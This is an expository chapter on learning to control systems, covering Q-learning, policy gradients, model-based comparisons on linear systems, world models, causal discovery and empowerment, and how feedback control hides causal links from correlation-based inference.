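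In the room with the burner, where a warm hour earns 1 and an hour of fuel costs 0.5, the correct values for $\gamma = 0.9$ are these:

| Room now | Burner off | Burner on |
|---|---|---|
| cold | 3.74 | 4.15 |
| warm | 5.42 | 5.32 |

Picking the larger number in each row of the table gives the thermostat's policy again, and this requires no knowledge of how the burner affects the room.

Suppose that every entry starts at zero, $\eta$ is 0.1 and the learner always takes the action with the higher estimate. It lights the burner in a cold room, pays for the fuel and lowers the entry for that action to −0.05. The entry for leaving the burner off in the cold is still zero, so the learner leaves the burner off the next time the room is cold. The room stays cold and the estimate stays at zero, so the learner never lights the burner again and earns nothing, when it could be earning 0.5 an hour.

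Watkins proved that the estimates converge to the correct values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks $\eta$ at a suitable rate. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, call the requirement to keep trying every action weak, because any algorithm that can solve the problem would have to meet it. Learners usually meet it by occasionally choosing an action at random. These random actions serve the same purpose as the probe $v$, although few descriptions of Q-learning mention persistent excitation.

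That paper's title states its thesis. Adaptive control methods are either *indirect*, estimating a model and deriving the controller from it, or *direct*, adjusting the controller without a model. Most adaptive methods at the time handled tracking, where the designer supplies a reference to follow. But someone who wants a robot to walk on two legs may be able to specify only that it should move forward without falling, not how its limbs should move. This is an optimal control problem, and the existing adaptive methods for such problems were nearly all indirect. They had to solve the planning problem again each time the model changed, whereas Q-learning makes one small correction per step.

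The thesis describes the algorithm correctly but fits much of the later practice of reinforcement learning less well. Recht points out that most of this work is *episodic*, meaning that the learner can restart the system any number of times, usually in simulation. An adaptive controller in a working plant gets a single run, and its mistakes affect the plant as they happen.

Learning Q-values without a model also makes it harder to adapt when prices change. If the price of fuel falls from 0.5 to 0.3, it becomes better to leave the burner on all the time. A controller with a model can change one number and recompute its policy, but a Q-learner has to relearn the values from new experience. *Dyna*, Sutton's 1990 architecture, combines the two approaches. The learner uses real experience both to update its Q-values and to fit a model, then applies the same Q-value update to steps that the model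 generates.

### Adjusting the policy by trial

*Policy gradient* methods need neither a model nor a table of values. They change the policy slightly, measure whether the total cost goes up or down, and adjust the policy in the direction that lowers the cost.

In the undisturbed room with $a = b = 1$, suppose each trial starts one degree off. The total cost is 1.81 with a gain of 0.4 and 1.62 with a gain of 0.6, so a learner that starts at 0.5 should increase its gain. If it moves by a tenth of the measured slope, the gain rises to 0.60. Two more rounds bring it to about 0.62, almost exactly the gain that the Riccati equation gives. The learner has used only six measured costs to get there.

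Success is less obvious when the gain is a large matrix. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, show that with three or more state variables, two gain matrices may each stabilise a system while their average lets it run away. The cost is therefore not a simple bowl, and a method that only ever moves downhill might be expected to get stuck. They prove that it doesn't. For some constant $\lambda$,

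$$C(K) - C(K^*) \le \lambda\,\lVert \nabla C(K) \rVert^2$$

where $C(K)$ is the cost of the gain matrix $K$ and $K^*$ is the best one. Wherever the slope is zero, the left-hand side must be zero too, so the only flat place is the optimum. They also show that a learner without a model can get as close to the optimum as desired, with a number of trials that grows only polynomially with the size and difficulty of the problem.

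The proof needs starting states that vary in every direction, because a learner can't find out how to correct a kind of deviation it never encounters. It also needs an initial controller that already keeps the system stable. This is a serious requirement when the system is unknown, and Fazel and colleagues suggest that local search methods may be unable to avoid it. Their analysis also assumes no random disturbances after the start.

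### Comparisons on linear systems

Even with polynomial growth, the number of trials can be very large. The most precise comparisons of the two routes date from around 2018 and use linear systems, where theory can give the exact optimum. The algorithms they compared are now outdated, but the reasons behind the results still apply.

Recht's first test was to move a mass to a target without using much force. The system has two state variables, position and velocity, and he let each method run it for ten steps at a time. One run with random inputs was enough to estimate the dynamics to three digits, and the certainty-equivalent controller was then nearly optimal. A method that fits Q-values by least squares also needed only ten observations. Policy gradient needed thousands of times as many samples as the model-based method, and it converged only when Recht added two refinements to the basic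 algorithm.

One reason for the gap is that, in a system with $d$ state variables, each step provides $d$ equations for fitting a model but only one for fitting Q-values. The basic policy gradient method is also sensitive to random variation. Recht estimates that subtracting a million from every reward makes it a million times slower, even though the best policy stays the same.

His second test was an idealised data centre with three heat sources, each with its own cooling device. Left alone, each source heats up by 1% per step and also warms its neighbours, so the fastest-growing pattern of deviations doubles in about 29 steps. Controllers designed by certainty equivalence often failed to stabilise this system. If the estimate for one source is too low by slightly more than 1%, that source appears to cool by itself, and the controller does too little to cool it. Recht and his collaborators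 addressed this by also estimating the model's likely error from the data and designing a controller that works for every system within that margin. The model-free methods did worse still, even with ten times as much data, and the least-squares method that had done well on the first test fell behind random search.

Tu and Recht turned the gap into a theorem. They took a family of systems with $n$ state variables and $d$ control inputs, in which the controller can cancel the predictable part of the next state in one step. After $N$ runs of length $T$, the excess cost of the model-based method is at most of order $nd/N$. For policy gradient, it depends on the *baseline*, an estimate of the expected cost that the method subtracts to reduce random variation. The excess is at least of the following order:

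| Baseline | Excess cost of policy gradient | Ratio to the model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Effectively none | $T^2dn^3/N$ | $T^2n^2$ |
| Exact value of the state | $Tdn^2/N$ | $Tn$ |
| Exact advantage of the action over the policy's average | $d^2n/N$ | $d$ |

With ten state variables, five inputs and runs of 20 steps, the ratios are 40,000, 200 and 5, ignoring constant factors. The last two baselines are better than any a real learner could have, because computing them exactly requires knowing the dynamics. Tu and Recht also prove that, on this family, no method that uses noisy linear feedback can improve on the order $nd/N$.

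These results favour model-based methods, but they come from a setting that suits those methods. A linear system of moderate size has few parameters, the set of candidate models includes the true system, and solving the Riccati equation turns an estimate into a controller almost instantly. Sutton and colleagues had already said that direct and indirect methods differ little in computation in such cases. Their argument for direct methods concerned nonlinear systems, where planning requires a lot of computation. A model can also be wrong in ways that more data won't fix, and there is an old argument that a good policy may be much simpler than a good model of everything the policy deals with.

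Experiments on simulated walking robots give some support to that argument. Recht and two colleagues tried random search on a standard set of these robots, using policies that were just a matrix of gains. The method matched the best published results on every task without a model or a neural network. But nearly a quarter of 100 training runs on the humanoid were slow to learn, and some of the gaits were peculiar. Recht concluded that the tasks were easier than researchers had believed and that the learned policies probably exploited approximations in the simulator.

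Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues studied the case in which a learner can't restart. They proved that the regret of their model-free algorithm over $T$ steps grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$, so making a run 100 times longer multiplies the regret by somewhat more than 22. On two linear systems, the algorithm was far more stable than the standard model-free method, but a certainty-equivalent controller that took some random actions had the lowest cost.

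### Learned world models and robot policies

Research on robots and other general-purpose agents now relies on large neural networks and large collections of recorded experience. Learning from scratch by trial and error is difficult with a physical robot, which can break things and cannot be reset instantly. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes three ways to use what a network has learned about the world. The agent can plan with it when making a decision, as in model predictive control; practise in situations the network simulates, which extends the idea of Dyna; or act directly from a trained policy, without explicit prediction.

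Some models predict future observations, such as the next frames of a video. Others compress each observation into a shorter internal description and predict how that description will change, leaving out details that don't matter for the task. For control, it matters more whether the model takes actions as an input. A *passive* model, trained on ordinary video, learns what usually happens next. An *action-conditioned* model learns what happens next if the agent takes a particular action, so its training data must include actions.

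The room with the 0.618 controller shows why planning needs the second kind. A passive model trained on its temperatures would always predict correctly that each deviation shrinks to 0.382 of its size, but it wouldn't help in choosing a different gain. Adding a column for the heater's output to the training data wouldn't change this if that output was always −0.618 times the deviation.

The same records are ideal for *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to predict what a demonstrator would do. They follow the rule $u = -0.618x$ exactly, so a few lines of data are enough to copy it, even though a demonstrator who never experiments reveals almost nothing about how the room works. The copy performs as well as the original as long as the room and the goal stay the same. If the heater loses half its power or fuel becomes more expensive, the records can't be used to calculate a new gain.

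Some recent systems, which Zhu calls *world-action models*, learn both kinds of prediction together. They treat a policy and a world model as different probabilities taken from one joint distribution over actions and outcomes. Suppose someone in a warm room runs the burner at random half the time. The policy is the probability that the burner is on, 0.5. The forward model gives the probability that the room stays warm if the burner is on, 0.95. The *inverse* model gives the probability that the burner was on if the room stayed warm, which is 0.61. An inverse model can supply likely actions for videos that don't record them, although its estimates depend on how the people in its training data behaved.

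As a result, the term "world model" is now used loosely. Zhu applies it to any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, and notes that even a policy can be said to contain one implicitly. To compare control methods, it is more useful to ask whether a system can predict the result of an action that its training data rarely or never show in that situation. The size of a video collection is a poor guide to this ability. If people always react to a situation in the same way, a million hours of video will not show the results of other actions, and the records of the room have the same gap.

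Zhu's formal statement of the goal leads back to dual control. The agent must find a single policy that earns a high average reward across many environments and tasks. It isn't told the dynamics of its current environment, but its policy can depend on everything it has observed and done so far. This history is useful even when the agent sees the full physical state, because past responses help identify the dynamics. If half of the training rooms had a heater and half an air conditioner, the policy with the best average result would begin with a push of about 2.5 degrees and then correct based on the result. Nobody would have to program this probe, but the agent would have to discover it during training. A policy that only imitated demonstrators who already knew their rooms would have no examples of such a push to copy.

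## How does a learner find out what causes what?

An engineer who estimates a heater's effect on a room already assumes that heaters may affect rooms. A learner without an engineer to supply such assumptions must first find out which variables affect which. This is hard because, as David Hume explained in 1739, we can observe that one event follows another, but we never observe the first making the second happen. According to Gopnik's encyclopedia article *Causal Learning* (2024), some later philosophers concluded that causation is only association. Most researchers on causal learning now define causation by intervention: $X$ causes $Y$ if changing $X$ from outside would change $Y$. Even with this definition, a learner still has to predict the effects of interventions from a limited set of observations.

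### The strength of a cause

Suppose that researchers give a drug to a random half of their volunteers. Of the people who take it, 75% get a headache, compared with 50% of the others. The simplest measure of the drug's effect is the *contrast* between these two figures:

$$\Delta P = P(e \mid c) - P(e \mid \neg c) = 0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$$

The psychologist Patricia Cheng argued in 1997 that the contrast understates how strong such a cause is. Half of the people who took the drug would have had a headache anyway, so the drug could make no visible difference to them. Of the other half, one in two got a headache. Cheng's *causal power* is the probability that the cause produces the effect when nothing else has produced it:

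$$\frac{\Delta P}{1 - P(e \mid \neg c)} = \frac{0.25}{0.5} = 0.5$$

The formula assumes that the drug and the background causes act independently and that either can cause a headache on its own. If the background causes produce a headache with probability $b$ and the drug produces one with probability $w$, then $P(e \mid c) = b + w - bw$, and solving for $w$ gives the formula.

The two measures give different predictions for a new group of people. If nobody in the group would otherwise get headaches, a power of 0.5 implies that the drug will give half of them a headache, whereas applying the same contrast of 0.25 implies that it will give a quarter of them one.

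For the burner in the earlier example, the contrast is 0.8 in a cold room and 0.35 in a warm one, but the powers are 0.8 and 0.875. The burner works about equally well in both rooms, but the warm room stays warm 60% of the time without it. A controller should use the contrast to decide whether to burn fuel, because the contrast measures how much warm time the fuel adds. Power is more useful for predicting what the burner would do in a different house, if Cheng's assumptions hold there. Those assumptions would fail for a drug that causes headaches only in people who are already prone to them.

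### Whether there is a link at all

Neither measure takes account of the number of cases. Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum (2005) proposed a third measure, *causal support*, which compares a graph that has an arrow from the cause to the effect with one that doesn't:

$$\text{support} = \log \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{arrow})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no arrow})}$$

Each probability is an average over all possible values of $b$, and of $w$ if there is an arrow. The graph with the arrow can always fit the data at least as well, because it has an extra number to adjust. Averaging removes this unfair advantage, since most values of that number fit badly. If all strengths are equally likely beforehand, and so are the two graphs, the odds come out as follows:

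| Effect with the cause | Effect without it | Contrast | Power | Odds that the arrow exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 60 of 80 | 40 of 80 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 79 to 1 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 9 |
| 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 | undefined | 1.4 to 1 |

The last two rows help to explain why people tend to rate a cause with zero contrast more highly when the effect is common than when it is rare. This makes sense if they are judging whether a link exists, even though it looks like a bias. An effect that never occurs is good evidence against a link. If the effect always occurs, the cause can't make it more common, so the data provide almost no evidence either way. Cheng and her collaborators later got answers closer to causal power by asking how many people without a headache would get one from the drug. The wording of the question seems to affect which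 quantity people estimate, so these experiments don't show that one measure describes human judgement in general.

### Learning from a few cases

Young children often draw a firm causal conclusion from two or three events, whereas it took 160 volunteers to reach odds of 79 to 1. In a well-known type of experiment, a machine lights up when the experimenter puts certain blocks, called "blickets", on it, and the child has to work out which blocks are blickets.

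In *Theory-based causal induction* (2009), Griffiths and Tenenbaum attribute this fast learning to assumptions the learner already holds. They call these assumptions a *theory*, which covers what kinds of things exist, which causal links between them are possible, and how an effect depends on its causes. With the machine, the learner might assume that blocks can light it but can't affect each other, that one blicket is always enough to light it, and that one block in six is a blicket.

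Suppose blocks A and B together light the machine. Either could be responsible, so the probability that B is a blicket rises from 17% to 55%. The experimenter then tries A alone. If the machine lights, A explains both events and the probability for B falls back to 17%. If the machine stays dark, B must be a blicket. Two trials are therefore enough for certainty, but that certainty comes mostly from the learner's theory of how the machine works. A learner who assumes the machine always responds to a blicket could be completely sure and wrong if it sometimes fails.

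Assumptions like these also reduce the number of graphs to consider. There are 25 graphs without cycles for three variables, 29,281 for five and about $4 \times 10^{18}$ for ten. Gopnik writes that children can learn such general assumptions, which she calls *overhypotheses*, from data by age four. For example, a child who assumes that beliefs and desires cause people's actions can ignore any explanation that leaves them out. She considers searching the remaining hypotheses an unsolved problem, even for methods that test only a sample of them.

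### Graphs from correlations

A learner can sometimes recover part of a causal graph from passive observations, without a theory of the mechanisms. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed methods for this in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), and Pearl worked on the same problem. Their methods rely on two assumptions that connect the graph to the statistics.

The *Markov condition* is that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its direct or indirect effects can further improve our prediction of it. In the graph $H \to T \to R$, a heater ($H$) affects the temperature ($T$), which affects a thermometer reading ($R$). If we already know the temperature, knowing whether the heater is on doesn't improve our prediction of the reading.

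*Faithfulness* is the converse assumption, that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. It rules out two effects that cancel exactly. Such cancellation rarely happens by chance, but a control loop can produce it when it counteracts a disturbance.

The *PC algorithm*, named after the first names of Spirtes and Glymour, works as follows:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
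2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent, either on their own or after holding other variables fixed. Record which variables had to be held fixed.
3. Find each case where two unconnected variables are both connected to a third. If the algorithm separated the two without holding the third fixed, draw arrows from both into the third.
4. Give the remaining lines a direction wherever the opposite direction would create a cycle or another pair of converging arrows that step 3 would have found.

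Suppose we add a window $W$ to the room, and people open it without regard to the heater. The heater and the window are independent, so the algorithm removes the line between them. Both are also independent of the reading when the temperature is held fixed, so it removes those two lines as well. The three remaining lines connect the temperature to the heater, the window, and the reading. Since the heater and the window were independent without the temperature being fixed, step 3 gives $H \to T \leftarrow W$. The last line must then be $T \to R$. An arrow from the reading to the temperature would converge with the arrow from the heater, which would make the heater and the reading independent without the temperature fixed, but they were independent only with it fixed. The algorithm has found the whole graph without an experiment.

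A learner can find out what causes what because two unrelated causes of one effect become related once the effect is known. The heater and the window are generally unrelated, but if the heater is on and the room is still cold, the window is probably open. When variables form a chain or share a common cause, the opposite happens, and two variables are related until we hold the one between them constant.

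If we remove the window from the records, we can no longer tell which way the arrows point. The graphs $H \to T \to R$, $H \leftarrow T \leftarrow R$ and $H \leftarrow T \to R$ all imply that the heater and the reading are independent once the temperature is fixed, and they imply no other independence. Thomas Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same places where arrows from two unconnected variables meet at a third. Testing for independence cannot distinguish such graphs, however much data we have.

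The basic PC algorithm also assumes that the records include every common cause of the recorded variables. It needs reliable independence tests, because wrongly removing one line in step 2 can reverse arrows elsewhere.

### What an experiment adds

An example with two variables shows why intervening is useful. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ each occur half the time and agree 80% of the time. The graphs $X \to Y$ and $Y \to X$ both fit these figures perfectly, so the odds between them are still even after a million observations.

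Now the learner sets $X$ to 1. If $X$ causes $Y$, then $Y$ occurs with probability 0.8. If $Y$ causes $X$, the intervention has no effect on $Y$, which still occurs with probability 0.5. Suppose that $Y$ occurs in 8 of 10 trials. The evidence then favours $X \to Y$ by

$$\frac{0.8^8 \times 0.2^2}{0.5^{10}} \approx 6.9 \text{ to } 1$$

Seven occurrences of $Y$ would favour $X \to Y$ by only 1.7 to 1, and five would favour $Y \to X$ by 9.3 to 1. If $X$ does cause $Y$, reaching odds of 100 to 1 typically takes about 24 trials. But setting $X$ can't distinguish $Y \to X$ from a hidden common cause, because $Y$ occurs half the time under both. To tell those two apart, the learner has to set $Y$ and watch $X$.

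With more variables, the choice of experiment matters more. Suppose passive data have narrowed the possibilities to the three graphs for the heater, temperature and reading, all equally likely, and each experiment gives a clear result. Setting the temperature identifies the graph, because the reading changes in the first graph, the heater in the second and both in the third. Setting the heater changes something only in the first graph, so two times out of three the learner still has two candidate graphs. Setting the temperature therefore yields 1.58 bits of information, while setting the heater yields 0.92 bits on average. An agent that only wants to know whether it can warm the room with the heater should set the heater anyway, since the difference between the other two graphs doesn't matter to it.

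Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005) worked out how many experiments a learner needs in the worst case. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, a graph of $N$ variables may take $N - 1$ experiments. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, about $\log_2 N + 1$ are enough. For 1,024 variables, that means 11 experiments instead of 1,023.

The logarithm comes from giving each variable a different binary number, which takes ten digits for 1,024 variables. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second randomises every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair some experiment sets one variable and leaves the other free, which reveals the direction of any arrow between them. One more round of passive observation shows which pairs are connected. These counts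 assume no hidden common causes, no feedback cycles and enough data in each experiment to detect every dependence. Each experiment also randomises 512 variables at once, which few agents can do, so in practice the number of experiments will usually be closer to the first figure.

An experiment should provide equally good evidence whoever chose it, and a study of children partly supports this. *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016) found that from the age of six or seven, children could use their own interventions to identify a causal chain. Older children chose more informative interventions, and children who chose more informative ones were more often right about the structure. In a second experiment, children who neither chose nor carried out the interventions did just as well. But their success didn't depend on how informative the interventions were, which suggests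 that they were learning in a different way.

### The schema mechanism

An agent can act before it has learned a complete causal graph. Gary Drescher's *schema mechanism*, a 1991 program inspired by Jean Piaget's account of infancy, learns small rules made up of a context, an action and a result, for example "if the room is cold, lighting the burner makes it warm". The program first looks for results that follow an action more often than they occur without it, which is a test for a positive contrast. Then it searches for a context in which the result follows the action more reliably.

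Drescher's program needed ready-made categories such as "cold" and "warm". Mugan and Kuipers, in *Learning Distinctions and Rules in a Continuous World through Active Exploration*, extended the idea to a simulated robot that receives only continuous measurements. The robot sits in front of a tray and begins by moving its arm at random. It learns that a push to the right tends to start its hand moving right. This rule often fails, so the robot compares the forces used when it succeeds and when it fails, and finds that the hand moves only if the force is above 300. The rule still fails when the hand is as far right as it can go, so the robot adds the hand's position to the rule as context.

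To reach a goal, the robot looks for a rule that leads to it, makes the first half of that rule its new goal, and repeats this until it reaches a movement it can make. As its rules improve, it spends less time on random movements and more time pursuing goals it sets itself. Mugan and Kuipers report that the robot learned to control its hand reliably and to move a block.

These rules are only partly causal. While the robot moves at random, its pushes don't depend on anything else in the scene, so a high contrast is good evidence that the push has an effect. But the robot also learns rules that link two events it didn't bring about, and such a rule may have a high contrast only because the events share a cause, as a falling barometer and a storm do.

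### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv (2005) proposed a way to measure how much control an agent has without reference to any goal. They treat the world as a communication channel, in which the agent "sends" an action $A$ and "receives" a later observation $O$. *Empowerment* in a state $s$ is the capacity of this channel, the greatest amount of information that actions can carry to the later observation:

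$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;O \mid s), \qquad I(A;O \mid s) = H(O \mid s) - H(O \mid A, s)$$

A heater with two perfectly reliable settings gives its user one bit of empowerment, and one with four gives two bits. If the setting is random regardless of how the user turns the knob, empowerment is zero, no matter how many settings there are.

Empowerment may conflict with what a designer wants. In the room with the burner, empowerment over a one-hour horizon is about 0.62 bits if the room is cold and 0.14 bits if it is warm, because a warm room often stays warm whatever the agent does. An agent that maximised only empowerment would leave the burner off and keep the room cold.

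In *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that empowerment connects causal learning to reinforcement learning. Bayesian causal learning involves an intractable search and explains little about how learners choose experiments. Reinforcement learning is about acting, but it usually relates an agent's actions only to rewards. Researchers have tried rewarding agents for novelty or information instead, but such an agent can get stuck watching television static, which is always new. Static doesn't increase empowerment, because no action affects it. An agent that seeks empowerment looks for things it can reliably vary, and on the interventionist definition of causation, those things are effects of its actions.

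Some of Gopnik's evidence comes from infants. In Carolyn Rovee-Collier's experiments in the 1970s, a ribbon tied a baby's foot to a mobile, so that kicking moved the mobile. Three-month-old babies varied their kicks, and they kept kicking even when they only glanced at the mobile to check that it had moved. In similar experiments by John Watson, babies smiled and cooed when their own actions moved the mobile, but not when it moved by itself. If seeing the mobile move were the reward, it shouldn't have mattered what caused the movement.

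Slightly older children also seem to treat actions as special. If two-year-olds see a hand push a toy car into a block and a light come on, they will push the car into the block themselves to get the light. If the car moves by itself, they learn to look towards the light when the car hits the block, but they don't try to make the light come on. Children don't start to infer what to do from correlations alone until they are about four.

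Gopnik argues that an accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that more empowerment leads to a more accurate causal model, at least an implicit one. Neither claim holds for Klyubin's measure of empowerment, channel capacity. It depends on the agent's body and environment, so a person who doesn't know what a switch does has as much empowerment as one who does. Learning raises the agent's estimate of its empowerment, or its ability to use it. More empowerment doesn't have to lead to a more accurate model either. A switch might warm the pipes, which then warm the room, or it might warm both separately. As long as the effects match, the switch gives the same control in both cases, and the difference would show up only if a pipe burst. An agent could therefore have full empowerment without knowing which causal graph is right.

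Gopnik defines empowerment as the mutual information between actions and outcomes, with a further reward for varied actions. But actions can carry information about an outcome without controlling it. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is bad can predict rain from their own behaviour without causing it. Klyubin's definition avoids this problem by considering actions chosen independently of everything else that affects the outcome, which makes them interventions. Knowledge of causes that no one can manipulate, such as the moon's effect on the tides, counts toward empowerment only if we include imaginary interventions, as Gopnik does, but no agent could receive a reward for imaginary interventions. These objections don't undermine her weaker claim that a drive for control leads a learner to many useful causal relations.

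Engineers have since combined the two ideas in learning agents. *Towards Empowerment Gain Through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Cao et al., 2025) uses a causal graph to make a learned world model easier to control, and adds a curiosity reward so that the agent doesn't rely too heavily on the graph it has found so far. The method was tested with three causal discovery algorithms in six environments. Compared with other causal methods, it found causal structure more accurately, needed less experience and reached higher final performance. Because these comparisons were with other causal methods, they are not evidence that an agent needs a causal graph.

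An agent also has to decide which variables to include in its model. Gopnik and Wu (2026) suggest in *What Is Worth Representing?* that it should keep the concepts that most increase its future ability to model and plan, and they call this *representational empowerment*. In their causal learning task, people built models at different levels of detail and chose the level that let them reach more goals over the one that matched the world most closely. Representational empowerment predicted these choices better than measures of information gain did.

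### What people learn by controlling a system

People can learn to control a system without being able to explain how it works. In a 1984 experiment, Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked volunteers to keep the output of a simulated sugar factory at a target by changing the number of workers. Practice made them better at the task but no better at answering questions about it. They may have learned what to do in particular situations without forming a model of the factory, or they may have formed a model they couldn't put into words.

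Davis, Bramley and colleagues (2018), in *A Causal Model Approach to Dynamic Control*, compared people with several kinds of artificial controller on the same problems. Each problem had three sliders on a screen that moved continuously and at random, and some sliders pulled others towards their own value or its opposite. Participants could push one slider up or down, and they earned money while a second, the target, stayed inside a green region. The third could pass effects from one to the other. Nobody told participants which sliders affected which. They had 20 seconds with each of 12 sets of connections, then another 20 seconds with the same set and a new green region. Davis and colleagues analysed data from 30 people.

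One artificial controller kept a probability for each of the 729 possible sets of connections, updated these probabilities as the sliders moved, and chose the action with the best predicted result. Another used proportional and integral control. Its only information about the connections was whether raising the first slider raised or lowered the target, which it inferred from the correlation between the two. The last was a neural network trained by Q-learning, with 200 practice runs on each problem before the test.

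The network did at least as well as the causal controller until the green region moved, and then its performance collapsed. The people and the other two controllers showed no such drop. This suggests that people hadn't simply memorised which key to press in each situation. But the network was trained with only one green region per problem, so its training didn't require it to handle another. A network trained on many regions might have performed better after the change.

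Across the problems, people's results correlated almost equally well with those of the causal controller (0.86) and the error-driven one (0.84). Davis and colleagues accept that they can't distinguish between the two with their data. In most of these problems, a person who knew only the direction of the effect could do nearly as well as one who knew the whole graph. People did worse than both controllers on some problems where feedback loops or outside influences disturbed the sliders.

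Two of the problems could better distinguish between the explanations. In these, the first slider affected the target directly and then, a moment later, in the opposite direction through the third slider. If the first slider stays still, the two effects cancel and the target drifts back to zero, so holding the target elsewhere requires keeping the first slider moving. Someone who knows both routes could work this out, but a controller that looks for a single direction of effect can't represent it. Davis and colleagues didn't investigate whether anyone found the strategy.

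Another test is to change the system itself. In an experiment by York Hagmayer and colleagues (2010), which Davis and colleagues describe, people who had practised on a system with a simple causal structure adapted sensibly when the experimenters disabled part of it. This suggests that they had learned which effects ran through that part. A controller that responds only to error would also adapt in time, so the strongest evidence is the first action a person takes after learning of the change, before any new error appears.

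## How do an agent's own actions mislead causal inference?

Random actions are good evidence of what causes what because they don't depend on anything else in the world. An agent with a goal acts for reasons that tie its actions to other variables. A researcher who watches a good controller can therefore get its causal structure badly wrong, and so can an agent that learns from its own actions or from records of someone else's.

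### Good control hides causes

Kennaway argues that control systems violate faithfulness, the assumption that variables are uncorrelated only when the causal graph requires it. His main example is the simulated integral controller from earlier, whose output $O$ cancels the disturbance $D$ in $P = O + D$. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, with the reference at zero, he found these correlations:

| Variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
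|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No, only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

In a heated room, $O$ would be the heat supplied, $D$ the weather's contribution and $P$ the temperature. The heater and the weather correlate almost perfectly, although the weather affects the heater only through the temperature. Both affect the temperature, but it correlates with neither of them.

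The first figure follows from the controller's rule. With the reference at zero, the rule is $dO/dt = -kP$, so the temperature is proportional to the output's rate of change. The average product of the output and its rate of change over a time $T$ is

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T O\,\frac{dO}{dt}\,dt = \frac{O(T)^2 - O(0)^2}{2T}$$

This shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, as long as the output stays within limits. The correlation between output and temperature is therefore zero for any gain and any disturbance the loop can handle. Because this doesn't depend on special parameter values, the usual defence of faithfulness, that two effects will hardly ever cancel exactly by chance, doesn't apply here.

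The other two correlations depend on how good the control is. Since $D = P - O$, and $P$ and $O$ are uncorrelated, a little algebra gives

$$\text{corr}(P,D) = \frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_D}, \qquad \text{corr}(O,D) = -\sqrt{1 - \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_D^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ stands for a standard deviation. In Kennaway's simulation the disturbance varied 23.2 times as much as the controlled variable, which gives 0.043 and −0.999, the same as in the table. A better controller would push the first figure closer to 0 and the second closer to −1.

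Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in a record of this length. A longer record would eventually show that the 0.043 correlation between temperature and weather is real, but the PC algorithm would still produce a wrong causal graph. With the short record, the temperature tests as independent of the other two variables, so the algorithm removes its lines to them and leaves only a direct link between the heater and the weather. With a very long record, it also keeps the line between temperature and weather. The heater and the temperature then test as independent unless the weather is held fixed, so the algorithm draws arrows from both into the weather, which would mean that heating a house changes the weather.

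### Ways around the problem

Kennaway concludes that no method relying on faithfulness can work on such systems. This is roughly right for methods that compare readings taken at the same moment, but there are other ways to find the causes.

A researcher could measure all the relevant variables and use ordinary regression. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a blog post, describes a hypothetical householder who checks the outdoor temperature every morning and sets the heating or cooling to offset it, with some random error. The indoor temperature no longer correlates with the outdoor temperature. But a regression of the indoor temperature on both the outdoor temperature and the setting still recovers both effects, because the random errors vary the setting independently of the outdoor temperature, as a small experiment would.

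Better control makes this experiment less informative, because the setting varies less at random. If the sloppiness and the other random influences on the house both have a standard deviation of one degree, 100 days of records are enough to estimate the effect of the setting with a standard error of 0.1. A householder with a tenth of the sloppiness would need 10,000 days for the same precision.

The regression's result also depends on what the controller senses. The householder responds only to the outdoor temperature, which is in the records. Kennaway's controller responds to the error, and so to every disturbance, including unmeasured ones. These are confounders because they affect both the output and the controlled variable. In one of Kennaway's simulations, the researcher can measure disturbances that account for 90% of the variation. Even so, the reported correlations imply that the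 same regression would estimate the effect of the output at about 0.02, when it is really 1.

Faster measurement is more promising. Kennaway's disturbance is unrelated to its values more than one second earlier, so if the readings are further apart than that, the data show no sign of the link between output and temperature. If they are much closer together, the change in output from one reading to the next is almost exactly proportional to the temperature error, and a regression on these changes recovers the gain. The sensor must be accurate enough to measure the error, which a good controller keeps very small.

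Kennaway also simulated disturbances too fast for the controller, and some variables then correlated with no others. He infers that no method could find their causal links without interventions. That inference is too strong, because the error still predicts each change in the output. But he is right that faithfulness still fails. An algorithm that deletes a link as soon as it finds two variables uncorrelated would delete the link between the error and the output.

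In *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, Boeken and Mooij (2026) take the idea of fast measurement to its limit by treating the whole path of a variable over time as a single object. Their causal graphs may contain cycles. They prove that if no chain of arrows leads from one process to another, intervening on the first has no effect on the second. Standard discovery algorithms also apply, as long as a researcher can test whether whole paths are independent. This approach suits Kennaway's controller, where the path of the error and the starting value together determine the path of the output. The two paths are therefore strongly dependent, even though simultaneous readings are uncorrelated.

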